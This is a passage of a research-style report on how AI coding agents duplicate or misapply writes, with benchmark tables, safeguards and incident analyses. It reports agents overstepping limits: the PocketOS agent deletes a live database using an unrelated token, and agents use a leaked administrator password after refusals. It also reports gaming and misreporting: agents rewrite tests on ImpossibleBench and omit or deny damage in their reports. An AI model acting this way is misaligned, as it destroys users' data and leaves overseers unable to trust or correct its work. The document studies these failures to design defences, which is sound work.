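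Most episodes used a minimal harness that Li wrote. Others used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent or OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the original tools, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key. Li also created a second version in which all of them do.

### How often agents duplicated a write

With the original tools and the minimal harness, the duplicate rates were as follows.

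| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading server error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, fixed delay | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled a lost acknowledgement well because they usually queried the service before retrying. Agents finished 99% of the tasks in which the write had never happened, so they weren't simply refusing to retry. More agents treated a server error as proof that the write had failed, although it may have taken effect in that case too.

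Under late commits, the same checking and then retrying caused duplicates. Of the 297 episodes in which the agent retried the write within a minute of the timeout, 69% ended in a duplicate. In another 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all of these ended in a duplicate. In nearly all of those 123, the agent had made the mistake, described earlier, of waiting only for the visibility lag. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never retried the write, 1% had a duplicate.

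Redelivery depends much less on the agent's behaviour, because both copies have taken effect by the time the agent gets its success message. The only protection is a key on the first request or a naturally idempotent write. Close to three quarters of the writes that Li targeted had neither (about 25 of the 34 or 35 in each set of tasks). The 74% duplicate rate therefore mostly reflects the mix of tools in LIMBO. A company whose tools all accept keys would see a much lower rate with the same models.

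### What the variance shares measure

Li summarises the results by estimating how much of the variation in duplicates comes from each part of the system. The calculation starts with a regression that predicts whether an episode will contain a duplicate. Its fit is McFadden's pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀,

where L is the likelihood of the observed results under the regression, and L₀ is their likelihood if every episode has the same chance of a duplicate. A value of 0 means that the factors don't help to predict duplicates.

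A Shapley calculation then divides R² among the factors. Each factor's share is the average amount it adds to R² across every order in which the factors could enter the regression. Suppose the tool contract alone gives an R² of 0.30, the model alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.40. The contract adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.20 if it enters second, an average of 0.25. The model adds 0.20 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters second, an average of 0.15. The contract's share is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, and the model's is 37.5%.

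Li calculated the shares separately for faults that an immediate read-back can resolve (lost acknowledgements, misleading errors and partial batches) and those it can't (late commits and redelivery).

| | Read-back resolves the fault | Read-back cannot resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model | 53% | 8% |
| Share of the tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Share of the type of fault | 18% | 10% |
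| Total pseudo-R² | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Duplicate rate | 11% | 66% |

The percentages are shares of the explained variation, not of all duplicates, and they depend on what Li chose to test. The harness experiment used only frontier models, which behave alike on the easier faults. Because these models varied less, the model's share fell from 53% to 39% and the contract's rose from 30% to 42%. The drop doesn't mean that models matter less to safety.

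The 8% share also obscures how much the choice of model matters under late commits alone, where GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of episodes and Grok 4.7 in 72%. The choice looks almost irrelevant when late commits are combined with redelivery, where all the frontier models scored 74% or 75%.

Before running the main experiment, Li registered a plan to analyse all these faults together. In that analysis, the type of fault accounted for 56%, the contract for 36% and the model for 9%. Li added the split into two groups later, so the figures of 53% and 81% are exploratory. The split has a sound theoretical basis, because Li's proof about late commits implies that checking will fail there, but nobody has yet tested the percentages on new tools.

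### When the harness matters

The choice of harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation where read-back resolves the fault and 0% where it doesn't. With the same models, the minimal harness had a duplicate rate of 26%, and the three production harnesses had rates of 27% to 30%. The harnesses differed far more in token use. Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens per episode, and the minimal harness used about 12,000.

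*UndoBench*, which tests recovery in twelve simulated workflows, also found little difference between two harnesses. After lost acknowledgements, agents using direct tool calls recovered in 47.0% of the cases they could handle without a fault, and agents using the LangGraph framework recovered in 46.5%.

These comparisons show only that the tested harnesses were similar. Li gave the production harnesses the same instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removed some of their differences. A harness that automatically resent every timed-out call cut exactly-once success across four models from 72% to 50%, because it repeated the write before the model received any sign of a problem. Automatic retries did no measurable harm when Li allowed them only for rate limits and brief unavailability, where the service had definitely not acted.

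LIMBO also never crashes the harness. In Xu's crash tests, every version of the harness received the same recorded model responses, so the difference in repeated effects can't have come from the model. If LIMBO had included crashes, the harness's share would probably have been much larger.

Some failures also involve two parts at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, study reported bugs at the point where a harness interprets a model's output. A failure there may require both an unusual output and code that mishandles it, so repairing either the model or the harness could prevent it. A Shapley calculation splits the credit for the joint effect, but a company deciding what to repair needs to know that one repair may be enough.

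### What happened when every write accepted a key

An experiment that changes only the tools is a better guide to what a company should do than the variance shares. Li ran one with four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Li also tested a guard, a software layer of fewer than 200 lines in the harness. It attaches keys where a tool accepts them, reads back before an identical retry, blocks repeats it can't check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. The table gives the duplicate rates.

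| Fault | Original tools | Original tools with guard | Keys on every write | Keys on every write with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

With the original tools, the guard eliminated the duplicates that a read-back can prevent but didn't help with the other two faults. Adding keys to every write greatly reduced the duplicates from those two faults. With both keys and the guard, agents achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. The remaining duplicates came from the missing and changed keys described earlier.

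The effect also appeared in other harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rate was 35% to 37% in all four harnesses with the original tools, and 0% in each when every write accepted a key.

*UndoBench* supports this result with different tasks. In its tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents that sent keys recovered from 33% of lost acknowledgements when only some services recognised the keys, and from 97% when every service did. But keys for single calls didn't repair workflows that had stopped halfway through a change. In four such workflows, agents that sent keys recovered in none of 315 cases, while agents that checked before retrying recovered in 80 of 309. All 80 successes came from one cloud deployment, where the agent could see which part was finished and do the rest. LIMBO avoids this problem because its keyed batches resume where they stopped.

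A service can also avoid duplicates and still lose data. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) describes a tool that empties a file before writing the new contents. An agent's original write stalls before emptying the file, and its retry succeeds. The original write then resumes and empties the file, so the contents that the tool had already confirmed saving are gone for a moment. The old write could also replace newer work, as the retry did when it overwrote the corrected delivery address in the earlier example.

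To test for this, Li checks whether a late copy of write A can change the result after a newer write B:

A; B; A = A; B.

If the two sides are equal, B can safely go ahead while an old copy of A is still in progress. Otherwise the harness should make B wait. On the Qdrant database, a rule that relied only on each write being idempotent left the wrong data in 5 of 15 trials. Li's rule left the wrong data in none and made B wait in only 6 of the 15. LIMBO's main experiments don't cover this hazard, because they measure how often an effect occurs, not whether an old write has replaced newer work.

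### Waiting instead of using keys

Li also measured the overhead of waiting for late commits. The wrapper used for this waited a set time after the original request, plus any visibility lag, before checking and retrying.

When every late request landed after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked in 99% of episodes, compared with 93% for keys with the guard. Waiting was therefore better when the limit was short and known. Episodes with waiting took an average of 3.8 simulated minutes, compared with 2.9 without the wrapper.

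The results changed when the delay ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |
| Perfect knowledge of pending requests | 99% | 19.5 minutes |

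The exact success rates depend on an assumption about delays. Li drew them from a log-uniform distribution, in which the chance that a request lands within Δ seconds is

P(δ ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ/40) / ln(7,200/40).

For one hour this gives 87%, while 82% of the delays drawn were an hour or less. If most real requests arrive within a few minutes, a short wait would work much better than it does in the table.

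### How checks and instructions changed agents' behaviour

Agents duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check them. Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes after a lost acknowledgement, misleading error, late commit or partial batch when they could not query the outcome, compared with 28% when they had an up-to-date query and 31% when the query lagged. Agents without a query asked the operator in 87% of episodes, while those with one trusted an empty answer even though the request might still be in progress.

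This doesn't mean that removing queries would make a tool safer, because the result comes from posts to a single social media platform and depends on an operator who always answers correctly. The operator also takes 15 minutes to respond, which is long enough for a request delayed by 90 seconds to go through. A real operator may look at the same incomplete list as the agent, or reply after two minutes that nothing has happened. Li also tested an operator who never answered, and the overall duplicate rate barely changed (26% instead of 28%). But that test covered many kinds of write, and most gave the agent another way to check.

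The guard also made one model less cautious. It tells the agent that the guard will check before any identical retry. Under late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes with the guard, compared with 12% without it, and checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. Its duplicate rate for this fault rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends that a harness attach keys silently, or state that an outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

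Small changes in wording also affected the duplicate rate. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, the rate for faults that a read-back resolves rose from 12% to 22%. It rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. The rate for late commits rose from 58% to 71%. Most ordinary requests don't include such a sentence, so the main results may understate how often duplicates occur in practice. In a separate test, removing statements about visibility lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

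A model's usual response to uncertainty can differ between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 65% of late commits in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls. When Liu and colleagues gave it a single decision in a supporting test, it left the outcome unresolved in all 128 cases. The tasks and settings differed, so the results are compatible, but a company shouldn't use one cautious answer to predict how an agent will behave over a long task.

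Agents rarely told the user about a duplicate. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had a duplicate, and the agent reported completion in 90% of them, as noted earlier. In 80% of the 1,279 episodes, the agent also listed no uncertain operations, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check.

### Choosing between training and tool design

Li used the models as their providers supplied them and trained none of them for these faults, so LIMBO doesn't measure what training can achieve. The results do show where training could help.

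When acknowledgements are lost, the weaker models could learn to check as reliably as the stronger ones already do, but software can do much of that checking for them. The table shows exactly-once success with the original tools.

| Addition to the harness or prompt | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code 1.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Five sentences of advice | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% |
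| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Perfect knowledge of pending requests | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

The guard brought the weakest of these models level with the others. But it relies on an accurate contract for each tool, so training is most useful for tools that have no written contract.

Training could teach an agent to stop and ask a person in late-commit cases. GPT-6 Astra's lower duplicate rate suggests that models can improve at handling these cases, and the agents that never sent the write again almost never created a duplicate. Asking takes a person's time and delays the task.

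Training can't prevent redelivery of a write that doesn't accept a key. Even software with perfect knowledge of pending requests reached only 87% success across the four models, and 95% of the episodes where duplicates remained involved redelivery. At most, an agent could learn to check for duplicates after a success message and compensate for them where the tool allows it.

The best investment also depends on the model a company already uses. Suppose that 100 writes suffer faults: 90 lost acknowledgements, 5 late commits and 5 redeliveries. At LIMBO's rates, a frontier model would create about seven duplicates,

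90 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.56 + 5 × 0.74 ≈ 7.

Over 90% of the duplicates would come from the ten late commits and redeliveries, so adding keys to the tools would help most. A weaker model would create about 23 duplicates, about 16 of them after lost acknowledgements. A company using the weaker model could prevent most of its duplicates by switching models or adding a guard, but would still need keys for the rest.

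Li recommends three additions to tool protocols: a standard way to pass a key, a declared query for checking each write, and documented limits on visibility lag and late requests. The table combines these with the measures a model or harness can take on its own.

| Fault | What a careful model can do | What the harness can add | What only the tool can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request or lost acknowledgement | Check, and retry only if the effect is absent | Run the check automatically, and reuse a saved key | A reliable query for the outcome, or recognition of keys |
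| Misleading server error | Treat the error like a timeout | Label the outcome "unknown" instead of "failed" | A reliable query for the outcome, or recognition of keys |
| Partial batch | Find the missing records and send only those | Compare the stored records with the saved request | Batches that resume under the same key, or that commit in full or not at all |
| Late commit | Don't retry without a key; ask a person | Resend with the saved key, or wait out a known limit | Recognition of keys, or a guaranteed limit on the delay |
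| Redelivery | Send a key with the first request, or look for duplicates afterwards and repair them | Attach a key to every first request | Recognition of repeated requests |
| Old attempt overwrites newer work | Wait for the old attempt to end before making the newer change | Track unfinished attempts and delay conflicting writes | Keys or version checks that reject the old attempt |
| Harness crash | Check unfinished actions after the restart | Save each intended action and its key before sending it | Recognition of keys, or a reliable query for the outcome |
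| Rate limit or other clear refusal | Wait, correct the request, or report the problem | Retry after the stated delay | An error that guarantees nothing happened |

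## Wrong actions that are executed correctly

Keys, status queries and commit points help a service carry out a request the right number of times, but the request itself may be wrong. Suppose the agent misreads invoice 1042 and charges $400 instead of $40. After a timeout, the harness resends the request with its saved key, and the customer pays $400 exactly once. If the agent then notices that no $40 charge exists and declares one as a new action, the new request gets its own key, and the service accepts it too.

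A database enforces only the rules people have given it. The rule "no charge may exceed the invoice total" would stop the $400 charge. But if two customers are called Silva and the agent charges the wrong one, the charge can satisfy every rule in the database.

An agent's request is executed correctly if the outside world changes as the request specifies, but it is a mistake of intent if the user wanted something else. Such mistakes are common in known incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model chose a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive.

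### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
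2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live database and its backups, and both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

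Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's mention of a Friday afternoon. He published his account the next day, before anyone had recovered the data, and wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

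Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict what a Railway token allowed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious.

When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the check the agent said it hadn't made could have prevented the deletion.

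| Safeguard | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Read-back after the deletion | No. It would have confirmed that the volume was gone, as the agent intended |
| Query before the deletion | Probably, if it had listed the environments that used the volume |
| Idempotency key | No. The agent sent one request, and Railway executed it once |
| Compensating action | Not one the customer could run. Railway's staff had to restore the data from the disaster backups |
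| Staging | Probably, if a person had reviewed the change. Railway offered this, but the agent's direct request bypassed it |
| Delayed deletion | Yes. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes |
| Backups under separate credentials | Yes, except for data newer than the last backup |
| Token restricted to web domains | Yes. Railway would have refused the request |

Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. The delay is useful here because the database can be recovered if somebody notices within two days that it is missing, even if nobody recognised the mistake in advance.

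*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a similar incident from February 2026. An agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots, and the data was restored from a copy that only AWS support could reach.

Kaya and colleagues also measured how well databases withstand such mistakes. They wrote 22 typical ones, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, and had a script run them on four database systems. Without backups, none could undo a committed mistake. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, all four recovered every protected record. The test made recovery easy, because nobody had made legitimate changes since the last backup.

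No permission setting or filter stopped a cleanup meant for test data from running on the live data. The account had permission to delete, so the database processed the command as an ordinary deletion. The PocketOS agent made the same kind of error.

### Where safeguards have gaps

A harness can hold back or log only the actions that pass through it. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, shell commands bypassed the rules that the harness applied to its own file tools. An agent that can't delete a file with the deletion tool can often run `rm` instead. Blocking `rm` doesn't help much, since a short Python program can delete the same file.

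Safeguards also depend on accurate descriptions of tools. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a check for unauthorised destructive actions and applies it to nine real incidents. The check would have caught a 2025 database deletion only if the provider had declared the tool destructive. If an agent deletes emails through a shell, the check can flag the unapproved command but can't identify the emails.

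A harmful result can satisfy an incomplete postcondition. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, five orders with negative totals broke a nightly revenue report, and the user asked the agent to make the report work again. An agent could satisfy the postcondition "the report runs" by deleting the orders. The researchers' main measure had a similar gap. It tracked a marked sample of records, so it missed 19 of 612 runs in which the agent deleted unmarked live orders. The researchers found these runs only by reading transcripts.

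Finally, an agent may be able to alter the records that people use to check it. Programmers often rely on Git, which stores the history of a project's files, to see and reverse an agent's changes. But Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete or overwrite, as Zhong and colleagues point out. The PocketOS backups had the same weakness, because one request could destroy them along with the original data.

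### EPISTEME: comparing declarations with effects

In November 2026, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, described a harness that makes a coding agent declare the purpose of each command. It works like this:

1. The model submits a type and a reason with the command. Of the seven types, three are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setup, lasting change, reversal and cleanup.
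2. The harness rejects the command if the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters.
3. It runs the command without network access and compares the files before and after.
4. It records a contradiction if the effects disprove the type, for example if a "read-only" command changed a file. It also flags any change to protected files, such as tests.
5. It writes the declaration, the effects and any findings to a journal that the agent can't reach.

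Suppose an agent declares that it is testing a hypothesis, but its command disables a line in a test file. The harness records a contradiction, because testing a hypothesis is a read-only action type.

Bobadilla and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by writing code to fit the faulty ones. An honest agent reports the problem. Two models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49.

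| Runs with cheating | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| The stated reason disclosed the cheating | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| The effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 runs with cheating (90%), all through the agents' stated reasons. In one of these reasons, the agent openly proposed a table of expected answers "to pass the unit tests". Comparing types with effects exposed no additional runs. This check had little opportunity to do so, because in 33 of the 49 runs the agent used file-editing tools to write code that fit the faulty tests. The harness itself assigns the type for those tools, so there was no declaration from the agent to contradict.

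The 90% figure may also be higher than a company would achieve. The researchers had already located the commands that carried out the cheating before two people judged the reasons. A reviewer who doesn't know which runs to examine has a harder job. These models had little incentive to conceal anything, and a model that had been penalised in training for admitting to cheating might write vaguer reasons.

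If a command's effects match its declaration, that proves only that the command had the declared kind of effect. The PocketOS agent could have declared a lasting change with the reason "delete the test volume to fix the credentials". The type would have been accurate and the reason might have been sincere, but the agent would still have deleted the wrong volume. EPISTEME also examines only files in the agent's workspace. If it allowed network access, a deletion at Railway would leave those files unchanged, so EPISTEME could at most warn that the command had declared a change but changed no files in the workspace.

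### What a commit point and an outside log add

A transaction doesn't check intent, but it lets people or software inspect the effects before release, as Cordon and Atomix do with their pre-commit checks. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, shows how much this can help with mistakes the agent didn't foresee. It holds back every file change until the user commits it, and the agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, the agent gets a list of changed files and can restore an earlier state.

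The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, it watched a deployment script delete the source folder and treated this as part of deployment. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the experiment didn't test whether users would.

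The list of effects was decisive because it showed the agent that a formatting command had deleted two documents, which the agent couldn't predict from the command's name. This benefit is limited to the file system, so YoloFS would not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers.

A log outside the agent doesn't establish what the user wanted either, but people can use it to check the agent's claims. This matters because agents' own checks miss many errors. In Kaya and colleagues' live trials, 739 runs caused damage. In at least 149 of them, people could not have relied on the agent to tell them what had changed. The agent wrote no report in 123 cases, nearly always because it had reached its turn limit, and in the other 26 its report omitted or denied the change. The researchers therefore advise comparing the stored data before and after the task to identify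 what to restore.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions can stop a wrong action even if nobody recognises it as wrong, but only if they block the operation that does the damage, as the live trials show. Kaya and colleagues had small language models work on nine database systems, using either the default account or a restricted one. The table gives the share of runs that permanently lost original records on four of the systems, not counting a backup copy.

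| Database | Default account | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, the restricted account could still delete rows. In some runs, the database blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table, and the agent deleted the table's rows instead.

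A restriction also fails if the agent can find a stronger credential. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one table. The password appeared in the output of 106 runs with restricted accounts, and the agent used it in 24 of them, usually after a refusal. In most of those 24 runs, the agent was trying to make a change that the user had requested. The models were small, so these rates may not apply to stronger ones. However, the PocketOS agent also found a token that allowed more than its task required.

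### What human approval costs

Crane's list of remedies includes a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. But a person can judge only what the prompt shows, and the PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to indicate that it held live data.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of a prompt affects decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

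The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
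| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with better decisions. It is uncertain whether the summary improved them further, because the adjusted difference ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

At the median times, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the summary. If only one of those requests were unsafe, a reviewer with the summary would, at the rates in the study, refuse about 14 legitimate requests and still have a 24% chance of approving the unsafe one. Real reviewers might be less alert than the volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

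Attention also tends to fall with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as they gained experience, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who turned approval off altogether because the prompts slowed their work, even though the agents could reach credentials for live databases.

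According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), asking for approval less often helps "only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter". A company can therefore let agents make easily reversible changes without asking, and require approval for the rest. Under this policy, the agent at PocketOS could have restarted test services freely, but a request to erase a volume would have gone to a person with the message "this volume holds the live customer database and its only recent backups".
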